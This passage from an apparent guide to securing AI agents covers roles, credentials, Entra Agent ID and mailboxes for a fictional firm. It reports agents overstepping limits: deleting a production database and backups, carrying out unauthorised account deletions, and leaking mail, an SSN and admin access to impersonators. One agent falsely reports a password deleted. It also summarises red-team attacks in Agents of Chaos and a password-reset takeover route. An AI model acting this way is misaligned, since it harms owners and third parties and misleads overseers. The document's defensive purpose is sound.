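In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji and Wu (2026) apply attribute-based rules to agents and track how information flows between agents and tools. They report that their system blocked various attacks with few false alarms. This tracking could help where the danger depends on what an agent has just read.

### A shop with a manager agent

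Anthropic tested dividing roles between AI agents in a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, a single agent named Claudius ran the shop, lost money and let staff talk it into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added two agents. A "CEO" named Seymour Cash set targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls.

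After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The agent refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic counts both as entirely lost revenue, whereas a discount gives up only part of the price. The shop had limited one way of giving money away while leaving others open, much as OpenCode's planning mode restricted editing but still allowed commands.

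The shop's results improved, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reads the weekly chart as showing steady profits from October 2025. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money in spite of the CEO agent. We can't tell from the profits what the new roles contributed, because other things had changed too. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for its stock and had to research prices before quoting them. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

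The CEO agent's record as a check is clearer. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

A second agent's review catches more when the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose the first agent accepts one in ten bad requests, and the second reviews everything the first accepts, with the same error rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad request in a hundred gets past both. If both agents make the same mistakes, one in ten still gets through and the second review catches nothing.

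Claudius could also become confused about who was in charge, and requiring an agent to get approval does little good if it can be wrong about who gives it. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a group of staff had voted and ended up announcing that an employee, Mihir, was the actual CEO. The people running the project had to step in.

Anthropic kept one limit outside the agents by giving Claudius no way to pay online, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Marlow & Pike should likewise leave approval of its purchase orders to the finance director instead of a second agent running on the same model.

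Clothius was a more successful addition than the CEO agent. Many of the custom products made a decent profit, although the shop's own branded hats sold very cheaply. Anthropic attributes this success partly to the "clear separation of roles", which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic didn't test this explanation by running the shop with and without Clothius under otherwise equal conditions, but it is reasonable because Clothius had its own products and tools, while the CEO agent mostly ruled on decisions that Claudius had already begun.

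### What a handover costs

A restaurant owner writes to Marlow & Pike's support agent to report that her glass racks arrived cracked and that she was billed twice for them. The support agent can open a return, but it can't see invoices, so it has to pass the billing problem to the billing agent. That agent needs her account, the order number and anything the support agent has already promised. If the order number is missing from the handoff, she has to explain everything again.

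Stettler and colleagues measured this kind of drawback in a test based on a service outage. Company policy required the agent to open a ticket, offer the customer an extension, then offer a credit, and pay a refund only if the customer declined both. A single agent with every tool completed 62 of 90 runs correctly. When a coordinating agent handed the work to specialists, they completed only 30 correctly. The specialists paid too early in 18 of the 30 runs that tested the refund step, compared with 9 for the single agent.

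With a software check enforcing the order of its steps, the single agent's early refunds fell to zero, and it completed 27 of those 30 runs. An enforced check therefore helped more with following a procedure than dividing the work did.

But the single agent did much worse in another test, where a user tried to exploit its access by claiming that a manager had verbally approved the deletion of some accounts. The single agent carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs, and the group of specialists did so in 3. When the researchers stopped the coordinator from calling the administration specialist, the group carried out no destructive actions. A company may need both procedural checks and limits on access, because the checks can't replace the limits.

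The effect of handovers also depends on the request and the model. When a conversation moved from billing to suspected fraud, the specialists succeeded in 53 of 60 runs and the single agent in 55. When one message contained two requests from different fields, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 10 of 10 runs as a single agent but only 1 of 10 with specialists, while Gemma 4 rose from 0 to 10. A company therefore needs to test the model it plans to use on its own mixed requests.

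These results probably exaggerate the overhead for Marlow & Pike. In the experiment, a coordinator had to delegate every request, whereas most of the company's customers write directly to the right address. Only messages that involve two roles need a handover.

### How many roles to create

If Marlow & Pike merged its support and billing roles, the restaurant owner would get one reply instead of two. But the merged role would have eleven permissions, and an agent that reads mail from anyone could also open the company's invoices.

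At the other extreme, twenty roles with one permission each would expose only one permission at a time. But answering a simple question about a delivery would take three agents, one to read the message, one to read the order and one to reply. With *n* roles, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might have to work together, which is 6 pairs for four roles and 190 for twenty. Most pairs would never exchange anything, but someone would still have to decide which ones are allowed to.

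Each role also needs updating as the work changes. NIST cites a European bank with more than 50,000 employees that identified about 1,300 roles, or roughly one for every 38 people. A company with four agents can review its whole list of roles in an afternoon, and it should keep the list that short unless it has a good reason to add more.

An article published by O'Reilly argues against basing agents' permissions on roles at all, because agents carry out separate tasks and a role gives them far more access than they need at any moment. It proposes permissions that cover a single job, such as reading three tables in a billing database, and expire when the job is done. The author's company builds infrastructure for controlling agents.

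The objection is fair, but it can be met without adding roles. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest keeping the role as the upper limit and narrowing the tools for each step within it. An agent adding up a bill, for example, has no email tool until the step where it sends the result. Marlow & Pike's billing agent could run its nightly reminders with only permissions 8 and 10, so a misled agent would expose two permissions instead of five. This requires software that grants and withdraws permissions for each task, which a small company may not have at first.

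For Marlow & Pike, four roles are a sensible start. The company should split a role further if that would keep a dangerous combination of permissions apart. If most requests to one agent end in a handover, it should consider changing the boundaries, either by merging roles or by adding a permission to one of them. For example, if half the support mail was about invoices, the company could let the support agent read the invoices of the customer who wrote in. That would raise the largest role from six permissions to seven and remove many of the handovers, without giving the support agent access to the rest of the billing work.

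## Giving each agent its own account and credentials

The table of twenty permissions has no effect until Marlow & Pike attaches each role to an account that its mail server and accounting software recognise. For each agent, the company must either lend it the access of whoever makes the request or give it its own account.

### Acting for a person or under its own account

Delegated access suits work on one person's data. Microsoft's example is an agent that schedules an employee's meetings and can manage her calendar but nobody else's.

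Working through an employee's account suits the billing agent badly, because the agent looks for late payers at night, when nobody is signed in. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* recommends giving an agent its own identity for scheduled tasks, for monitoring and for sending email from its own mailbox. If the billing agent used a clerk's account, it would also stop working when she left and the company closed that account. An agent with its own account would keep running, but somebody would have to remember to switch it off.

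A separate account also helps establish who was responsible for an action, but only partly. From Graeber's logs, an investigator could easily blame an employee for an email that an agent sent on her behalf. If the billing agent has its own account, the log names the agent, but may not show which employee told the agent to send a stern letter to the Harbour Hotel. The company has to record that separately, for instance by requiring a ticket number with each request.

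The gap matters more when several people give instructions to one agent. Suppose a clerk asks the billing agent in a group chat for a list of late payers, and the warehouse manager adds, "Send it to me too." With delegated access, the software has to work out whose permissions apply at each step. With its own account, the agent has one fixed set of permissions. This is simpler to run, but the agent could become a "confused deputy", using its own permissions to send the warehouse manager data that the manager isn't allowed to see.

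Some security staff distrust delegated access altogether. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." His objection is strongest when an employee gives an agent her password, because the agent can then do everything she can. It is weaker against delegated access in Microsoft's products, where the agent's own permissions limit what it can do for her, but that limit helps only if someone has kept those permissions narrow.

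Marlow & Pike doesn't have to use the same arrangement for everything an agent does. The billing agent can send its nightly reminders under its own identity and use the finance director's permissions when she asks it a question.

### What NIST recommends

NIST began its work on agents' accounts with a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asked organisations what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last longer than one task, and how to issue and withdraw an agent's keys. The paper mostly lists standards that NIST was considering, although IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes it as detailing best practices. The concept paper does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources,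 so it offers little help if an unknown customer's purchasing agent emails support@marlowpike.example.

NIST took clearer positions in August in *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. They argue that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that security staff have spent decades trying to eliminate.

Employees often give an agent their own login because that is the quickest way to get it working. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They also warn that an agent may ask for a login itself. Some tool connections let an agent pause and ask the user for more information, and nothing in that feature prevents it from asking for a password.

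Another is giving agents keys that work for months or years, which then sit unprotected in settings files and logs. The post also criticises broad access, which is more dangerous for agents than for staff because agents work faster and may pursue a goal in ways nobody expected. IT Brew reports such a case from May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. When an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task, it deleted the company's production database and the backups. The chief executive blamed the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. That is one party's explanation, but a routine task shouldn't have needed that permission.

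Asking a person to approve each new access request is also only a partial answer. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The same habit weakens delegated access, which depends on a person's consent.

NIST published the newest guidance, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the guidance's ten principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its own actions. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

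NIST also acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples built in its laboratories. NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis through the project's home page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026, so anyone searching for the guidance may need to use it.

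### Keys, tokens and proof of possession

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request, like a password. Many services accept a key from anyone who has it. NIST notes that such keys usually give broad access to a service and don't prove who is using them. If a contractor finds the billing agent's key in an old settings file, the accounts software can't distinguish the contractor's requests from the agent's.

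An access token can be much narrower, because it can specify the permissions it carries, the one service it is for (its audience) and its expiry time. The identity service signs the token, so the receiving service can detect a forged or altered one.

These limits work only if the receiving service checks them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines recommend that a service check a token's signing key, issuer, audience and validity period before granting access. Biometric Update cites Microsoft's Storm-0558 investigation, which found that a system had accepted forged business tokens signed with a key meant for consumer accounts. The guidelines are voluntary unless a policy or contract makes them binding, and they cover agents only in general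 terms.

Most such systems use the OAuth 2.0 standard to issue and deliver tokens. OAuth lets the billing agent get a token for sending mail without having an employee's password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower permissions, such as sending one particular invoice.

But the agent's software still has to prove its identity when it asks for a token. If it uses a stored secret, the company has the problem of the long-lived key again. With SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), the system that runs the agent checks which program is asking and issues it a cryptographic identity, so nobody has to store a permanent secret in a settings file.

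Ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which means that anyone who gets hold of one can use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to the software that requested it:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When the software requests a token, it proves that it has the private key, and the identity service ties the token to the matching public key.
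3. With each later request, the software sends the token and a short statement about that request, signed with the private key.
4. The receiving service checks the signature and refuses the request if it doesn't match the key tied to the token.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it works | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Often the whole service | Until someone replaces it | The key |
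| Short-lived bearer token | One service, with listed permissions | Until it expires | The token |
| Short-lived token with DPoP | One service, with listed permissions | Until it expires | The token and the private key |

A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a key that the company replaces once a year. Even in 30 minutes, a thief sending one email a second could send 1,800 false payment reminders.

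The credential standards protect only against theft and impersonation, so they don't stop an agent from misusing its own credentials. If a hostile message persuades the billing agent to email a customer list to a stranger, the agent's software will still request a valid token and sign the request correctly.

### How Microsoft Entra builds an agent's account

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for agents' accounts, has four parts. An administrator creates them in this order:

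1. **The blueprint** is the template for one kind of agent. It sets out the permissions that the agent needs and how it signs in.
2. **The blueprint principal** represents the blueprint in the company's own directory, and it is where an administrator grants permissions. Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users*, a set of notes from one of the company's own agent projects, warns developers that creating a blueprint doesn't create the principal automatically.
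3. **The agent identity** is the account of one particular agent. It has its own identifier and a link to its blueprint.
4. **The agent's user account** is the optional second account, for agents that need a mailbox or a place in Teams.

A blueprint can't create user accounts by default, so an administrator has to give it permission first. The user account needs a Microsoft 365 licence to get a mailbox, which usually takes 10 to 15 minutes to set up but can take a day. Microsoft's project notes advise against a user account for an agent that only calls other software.

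The user account signs in through a chain of tokens, with no person taking part at any stage. The blueprint presents its credential to Entra and receives a token, which the agent identity uses to get its own token. The agent identity then presents both tokens to request one for the user account.

Because of this chain, the agent doesn't need a password, so its account has none for an outsider to steal and use on a login page. Microsoft also restricts interactive sign-in so that nobody can use the account as an ordinary employee account. An agent can't answer a prompt on a phone, so Microsoft exempts these accounts from multi-factor authentication, the second check that staff go through.

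The weak point is therefore the credential at the start of the chain. Semperis, an identity security company, says an agent identity has no password, certificate or secret of its own and relies on its blueprint to get tokens. If Marlow & Pike made all four agents from one blueprint, they would have separate names in the log but share a credential, and anyone who stole it could probably act as any of them. This is also why Graeber worried when his test agent added a secret to another group's blueprint, since anyone who knew the secret could sign in as that blueprint and get tokens for its agents.

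Microsoft recommends that production systems use a federated identity credential for the blueprint. Entra then trusts proof from another system, such as the cloud platform where the agent runs, instead of a stored secret. The organisation should also create a separate blueprint for each of its four roles.

### What an agent inherits

Agents can inherit permissions from their blueprint, so an administrator doesn't have to approve the same request for each one. According to Semperis, this works only if the blueprint lists the service whose permissions its agents may inherit, such as mail, and an administrator also grants the permission itself to the blueprint principal.

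When Entra issues a token, it combines what the agent inherits with what an administrator has granted to that agent directly:

agent's permissions = (permissions inherited from the blueprint) ∪ (permissions granted directly)

For delegated access, the overlap with the person's permissions then applies as before. For an agent working alone, the combined set is the limit.

The "allAllowed" setting passes on to agents every eligible permission that the blueprint principal has for a service, which may be far fewer than the service offers. It also passes on permissions granted later. If an administrator gives the support blueprint a new permission for one agent's special project, every agent made from that blueprint gets it too, including any created afterwards. For delegated permissions, a beta version of the system lets the administrator name up to 40 permissions per service instead.

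A company can also overlook inherited permissions during a review. Semperis found that the stable version of Microsoft's programming interface left them out of an agent's record, while the beta version included them. A checking tool built on the stable version could therefore miss the billing agent's permission to send mail.

Agents that a company made in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry before Agent ID existed may not fit this structure. Entra records them as ordinary applications without a blueprint, so an administrator has to look for them separately.

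### Roles and permissions that Microsoft blocks

Entra has administrator roles for running the company's systems, which are separate from the job roles in Marlow & Pike's table. Microsoft doesn't let agents hold the most powerful ones, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. An administrator also can't give an agent a custom role or put it in a group used to assign administrator roles.

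Microsoft's blocks on high-risk permissions apply to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches data in Microsoft 365. They prevent an agent from getting permission to edit every user's profile, manage all applications or change role assignments. An agent can still get permission to read every profile, which Microsoft considers acceptable for an agent that draws organisation charts.

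Microsoft says that agents can have only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", but its list of permitted roles has more than 80 entries, including Exchange Administrator, which manages an organisation's mail system, and SharePoint Administrator, which manages its shared files. Semperis considers some of the permitted roles as sensitive in practice as the highest tier of access. Microsoft's restriction guards against the worst mistakes, but an organisation still has to choose its agents' permissions.

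Billing Administrator is one of the permitted roles, but none of the billing agent's five permissions requires it. The role is for managing Marlow & Pike's own Microsoft purchases and subscriptions, not its customers' invoices, so the name could mislead the company into assigning it.

Microsoft says agents' user accounts can't have privileged administrator roles, yet Semperis assigned three of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. All three are on Microsoft's list of roles permitted for agent identities, so the cause may be inconsistent documentation rather than a failed check. Either way, administrators can't rely on the general statement and should try the assignment on a test account.

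Semperis also reports a recurring flaw in Entra, where roles meant for a narrow set of accounts turn out to reach more accounts or more sensitive ones. Its latest examples are excessive permissions in the AI Administrator role and a finding by Silverfort, another security company. Agent ID is exposed to such flaws because Microsoft built it on existing records for applications and users. Every part of the system that handles those records has to apply the extra restrictions for agents, and one omission can create a way around them.

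An older flaw of the same type let people with a role for managing applications add a credential to a powerful application, sign in as it and use its permissions. Microsoft later reduced some of the risk by introducing a lock on the relevant settings. Marlow & Pike should therefore keep the list of people who can administer its agents short, and review it as carefully as the agents' own permissions.

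Agent ID is still changing. According to Microsoft's project notes, in May 2026 the tools for managing blueprints used the stable version of the interface, but creating an agent's user account still required the beta version. A company that builds on the beta parts will probably have to revise its setup.

NIST notes that many other suppliers are also building registries, credentials and delegation systems for agents. Auth0's tokens distinguish the user from the agent, much as Microsoft's do.

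### The billing agent's account

Marlow & Pike can now fill in an entry for the billing agent:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Account | Its own agent identity, from a blueprint used only for billing |
| User account | None, unless it needs a full mailbox or a place in Teams |
| Sponsor | The head of accounts |
| Tokens | One hour, with a separate token for each service |
| Expiry of access | 90 days after approval |

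The sponsor should be someone who would notice if the agent did something odd. The head of accounts knows which customers are in dispute and which have agreed to pay late, so she would recognise a reminder that shouldn't have gone out. The IT manager could keep the agent running but probably wouldn't spot the mistake. If the head of accounts leaves, the company has to name a new sponsor before it closes her account.

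A one-hour token lifetime is a compromise. The nightly run might take 20 minutes, so one token for each service would normally cover it. Ten-minute tokens would give a thief less time, but the agent would have to renew them during the run, and the reminders would stop halfway if the identity service was briefly unavailable. Lifetimes longer than an hour are harder to justify because some services check tokens without consulting a central system, and Biometric Update notes that tokens can't always be revoked immediately on those services.

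An agent's access needs its own expiry date, even if its tokens are short-lived. According to Microsoft's project notes, once an administrator has approved an agent's use of its user account, the agent can keep requesting new tokens until someone withdraws the approval or deletes the account. Over 90 days, it could obtain 2,160 one-hour tokens in a row.

Entra can set this date through an access package, a bundle of permissions with rules about who may request it, who must approve it and how long it lasts. The head of accounts can ask for an extension on the agent's behalf, and the finance director can approve it, so the person who relies on the agent every day isn't the only one deciding whether it still needs access. The date shouldn't fall at the end of a month, when a lapse would hold up the most invoices.

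When an agent's job ends, the company should delete its account instead of renaming it for another agent. Microsoft's project team considered a pool of reusable accounts but rejected it because leftover permissions and log history would pass to the next user. For example, a marketing agent given the billing agent's old account might still be able to read invoices.

Marlow & Pike's accounts software may not accept Entra's tokens, and many smaller products offer only an API key. In that case, the company should create a key for the billing agent alone, with the narrowest access the product allows, and replace it every 90 days. The key belongs in a password store that the agent's software can read and the model can't. If the key were in the prompt, a customer could ask for it by email, and the model might include it in the reply.

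## Giving each agent its own email address

Customers see the email address of Marlow & Pike's support agent but not the account behind it, so they can't tell whose mailbox the agent is reading. The company can connect an agent to email in four ways, which differ most in how much a misled agent could read.

### Four ways to connect an agent to email

The quickest way to give an agent email is to let it use an employee's inbox. If the support agent used the head of customer service's inbox, customers would see her name as the sender, and their replies would land among her other mail. A misled agent could read everything there, including staff appraisals and her payslips. Graeber's test email also suggests that an agent can write in someone's name without leaving a copy in Sent Items, so she might not learn of a message until a customer answered it.

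Several clerks can open a shared team inbox with their own logins. If the agent uses it too, customers see the team's address and reply to it, so a clerk can spot a bad answer from the agent and correct it. But the agent can read all the team's correspondence, including anything the clerks have sent each other there. A clerk and the agent may also answer the same complaint separately and promise different things.

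An alias is an extra address that delivers into an existing mailbox. Marlow & Pike could make support@marlowpike.example an alias for the head of customer service in a minute. It would look like a separate inbox on the website, but replies would land in her mailbox, and the agent would normally need access to all of it. Depending on the mail system's settings, the agent's answers might also go out under her main address.

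An agent with its own mailbox appears as the sender of its emails and receives the replies. If someone misleads the agent, it can read only the emails in that mailbox. But a customer who writes "please get a person to ring me" may be writing to a mailbox that no person opens. The head of customer service therefore needs access to the agent's mailbox, which she can have without giving the agent access to her own.

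| Arrangement | Sender the customer sees | Where replies land | What a misled agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's inbox | The employee | The employee's inbox | All of the employee's mail |
| Shared team inbox | The team | The team's inbox | All of the team's mail |
| Alias | The alias, or the main address | The mailbox behind the alias | Everything in that mailbox |
| Agent's own mailbox | The agent | The agent's mailbox | Mail sent to the agent |

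Marlow & Pike chooses the last arrangement for all four agents. This doesn't require full user accounts, because an agent can access an ordinary mailbox as an application.

### What an address proves

The basic email protocol lets a sending computer put any address in the "From" line. Receiving servers therefore use three checks, which rely on records that the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @) publishes on the internet:

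1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for the domain.
2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature to each message. The receiver checks it against the domain's public key and can detect changes to the signed parts.
3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires SPF or DKIM to pass for the domain in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

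Nylas, which sells email accounts for AI agents, uses all three checks to filter incoming mail for spam and adds a DKIM signature to outgoing mail.

Suppose the support agent tells a café owner that Marlow & Pike will refund her £400. The message passes every check because it came from the company's domain. But the agent had no authority to promise a refund, and the café owner can't tell that from the message. Her mail program may treat it as more trustworthy because the checks passed.

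The checks don't identify a person either. Mail programs show a display name beside the address, and the sender can type any name there. An impostor could open a free email account, call himself "Finance Director, Marlow & Pike", and pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC for the free provider's domain. A clerk reading on a phone, where the address is often hidden, might believe him. A model that receives only the display name has even less information than the clerk.

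The software should therefore give the agent the full address and the results of the checks, and use the address to find the customer's record. Even a correct address isn't enough for a risky request, because someone may have broken into the account. If a supplier emails the operations agent with new bank details, a member of staff should ring the supplier on a number the company already has.

Marlow & Pike also has to decide whether to tell customers they are writing to an AI. Nylas describes its accounts as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account" to anyone who deals with them. That is a good reason to label them, since customers may not find out otherwise. A customer who knows a model wrote the answer can question a surprising promise or ask for a person.

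An attacker who sees the label learns that prompt injection might work, but could probably find that out anyway with a few test messages. Marlow & Pike puts "AI assistant" in the display name and adds a footer with a phone number for reaching a person. Software should add both, so that neither depends on the prompt. Some places also require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, so the company should check the law where its customers live.

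### What arrives in a mailbox

Anyone who knows the support mailbox's address can send messages to it, and some of the messages that arrive can be used to get into other systems. Yet the table of twenty permissions gives "read the support mailbox" a single line, just like "read stock levels".

Password resets are the clearest example. Suppose someone at Marlow & Pike once registered the company's account with a courier under support@marlowpike.example. An attacker could take over that account in four steps:

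1. The attacker asks the courier's website to reset the password for that address.
2. The courier emails a six-digit code to the support mailbox.
3. The attacker writes to the support agent as a customer and asks for the code that "our delivery partner" has just sent.
4. If the agent includes the code in its reply, the attacker sets a new password and can redirect deliveries.

The agent needs only permission to read and reply to email, not access to the courier's website. Nylas promotes a harmless use of the same ability, in which a test agent signs up for an outside service, finds the code or link in the verification email and completes the registration without human help.

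The company should never use an agent's address to register for other services. As a precaution, it can also have the mail server redirect password-reset messages to a member of staff. Moving them to another folder won't help if the agent can read the whole mailbox.

Forwarded files are a more ordinary problem. A clerk who wants help with one customer's order might forward the support agent a spreadsheet listing what every customer owes. The agent can then read billing data its role was meant to exclude, even though no administrator has changed its permissions. Microsoft warns that an agent with its own user identity may later use a forwarded email in its answers to other people.

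An agent with a user account can gain access in other ways too. It may receive a meeting invitation with confidential papers attached. According to Microsoft, it can also join groups and inherit their permissions, including dynamic groups, which select their members by rule. If a rule adds everyone in the customer service department, the agent could gain access to the group's files as soon as someone enters that department on its account. Connecting the agent as an application, without a user account, avoids the problem with groups, but clerks can still forward things to it.

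Filtering what the model receives can limit the damage. When Microsoft's Sales Development Agent answers a customer, software outside the model removes unrelated or sensitive information about other deals. Microsoft doesn't enforce this for agents built by other companies, so Marlow & Pike would have to build its own filter or ask its supplier for one.

The company can also limit how much old mail the agent can reach. If the support mailbox receives 50 messages a day, it holds 18,250 after a year. Moving messages to a separate archive after 90 days would leave about 4,500. Staff could still look up an old dispute, but a misled agent could reach only about a quarter as much mail.

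### Six agents with mail accounts and few limits

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when agents have mailboxes and almost no restrictions on using them. They set up six agents on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's email. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, a ProtonMail account, its own cloud computer and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

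Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies, most of them of agent failures, and five more in which the attacks were largely unsuccessful.

The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One researcher told an agent named Ash that he urgently needed some missing emails, and asked for a list. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, Ash sent nine unrelated messages in full.

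Another agent, Jarvis, refused when a researcher who wasn't its owner asked for the social security number in an email. But when the researcher asked for the contents of the email, Jarvis returned them, including the social security number and a bank account number.

The data in both leaks came from mailboxes but went out through Discord, so limiting whom the agents could email would have stopped neither. A company that restricts its support agent's outgoing mail also has to consider any chat channel the agent can reply through.

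A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by taking the same Discord display name. Ash detected the impersonation in the original channel because the account's user number hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the false name. It then deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative access.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to send Ash a false emergency message claiming that an invented person was planning to harm Chris and all Jews. She told Ash to warn all its contacts, and it emailed its entire mailing list. Recipients began asking her about the message within minutes. The impersonation took place on Discord, so the emails came from Ash's real address, and checking that address wouldn't have exposed the lie.

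Some failures needed little or no deception. A researcher sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working. In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it reset its whole email setup with her approval, which cut off its own access to its mail. Ash reported that the password was gone, but Chris could still see the email on ProtonMail's website.

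In the web version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues report that an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered. They eventually limited it to unread mail.

The agents also resisted several attacks. Ash refused to forge a sender's address, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number by editing the stored emails directly. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of a fake system command.

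Two agents, Doug and Mira, also rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which the email said was compromised. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given the same answer. To check a claim like this, Marlow & Pike needs a contact route that doesn't depend on the suspect account, such as a phone call to a known number.

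Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failed attempt, so readers can't tell how many attempts an attacker would typically need.

The study gives only one rate, a rough one, in its web version. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" that he could secretly edit, and then added harmful instructions. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding within five. Rewording after each refusal might raise the chance further, so a single refusal is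 weak evidence that an agent is safe.

The setup also limits what we can learn from the study about ordinary companies. According to the web version, the researchers removed OpenClaw's default restrictions and ignored its advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. A support agent has to talk to strangers, but it doesn't need to run commands or rewrite its own instructions. The study is good evidence that agents can mistake a stranger for someone with authority, but we can't infer much from it about how often an agent with a well-restricted mailbox would cause harm.

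### Restricting the agent to one mailbox

An application with permission to read mail can by default read every mailbox in the organisation, according to Microsoft's *Limiting application permissions to specific Exchange Online mailboxes using Application Access Policies*. At Marlow & Pike, a support agent with this permission could read the mail of all 60 staff. The article describes an older way to restrict this access, which Microsoft no longer recommends for new setups.

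Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes the replacement. An administrator defines a scope, meaning a set of mailboxes, and gives the application a role within it. For example, an agent with the role "Application Mail.Read" and a scope containing only the support mailbox can read that mailbox and no other.

It is easy to cancel this limit by accident. Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, adds its own permissions to any that the application already has in Entra:

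mailboxes the agent can read = (mailboxes allowed in Entra) ∪ (mailboxes allowed in Exchange)

If an agent already has permission in Entra to read all mail, adding a narrower permission in Exchange doesn't limit its access. The administrator also has to remove the broad permission. With delegated access, the agent can do only what both its own permissions and the user's permissions allow.

Microsoft provides a test command, but it ignores permissions granted in Entra, so it could report that the finance director's mailbox is out of scope while the agent can still read it. A better test is to have the agent's account try to open her mailbox and confirm that Exchange denies access.

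Changes to an agent's access can take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply, although the test command shows them at once. An agent might therefore still be able to open the support mailbox for a while after an administrator has removed its access. Microsoft's article doesn't mention Entra's newer agent identities, so the company should test the whole arrangement with one of them before relying on it.

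### Restricting who can receive mail

An agent restricted to one mailbox can still send mail to anyone. In *Management Scope*, a 2025 question on Microsoft's support forum, Rising Flight asked how to let an application send mail only to certain recipients. The accepted answer explains that Exchange's application limits control which mailboxes the application can use, and recommends adding a mail flow rule that rejects messages to anyone outside an approved list.

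An AI-generated answer on the same page wrongly suggests that an application access policy would limit the recipients. An administrator who followed that advice could leave the application able to email strangers. The accepted answer comes from an anonymous forum user, but it fits Microsoft's description of those policies.

The company should test the mail flow rule with a message addressed to both an approved and an unapproved recipient. The suggested rule has an exception for approved addresses, and if Exchange applied that exception to the whole message, the unapproved recipient would get a copy too.

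A fixed list of recipients suits Marlow & Pike's operations agent, which writes to the same few suppliers. The support agent's list would have to change whenever a customer joined or updated an address. Even with an up-to-date list, the agent could send one customer another's order history, so it still needs the rule already set for its role, which lets it reply only to the customer who wrote.

Nylas instead lets customers block chosen recipients, and leaves lists of approved recipients to the customer's own software. According to Nylas, it checks every recipient, including those in the hidden "Bcc" field, and refuses a message to a blocked recipient before it leaves. This is useful for blocking a competitor's domain, but a stranger can write from any of millions of other domains.

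These blocking rules also apply to every agent in the same Nylas application, so a rule meant for the support agent could stop the operations agent from writing to a supplier. Outgoing rules can match the sender as well as the recipient, so the company could limit a rule to the support agent by adding that agent's address as a condition. This information comes from Nylas's own documentation rather than an independent test, so the company should check each rule by trying to send messages it should block.

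### Filtering incoming mail and limiting volume

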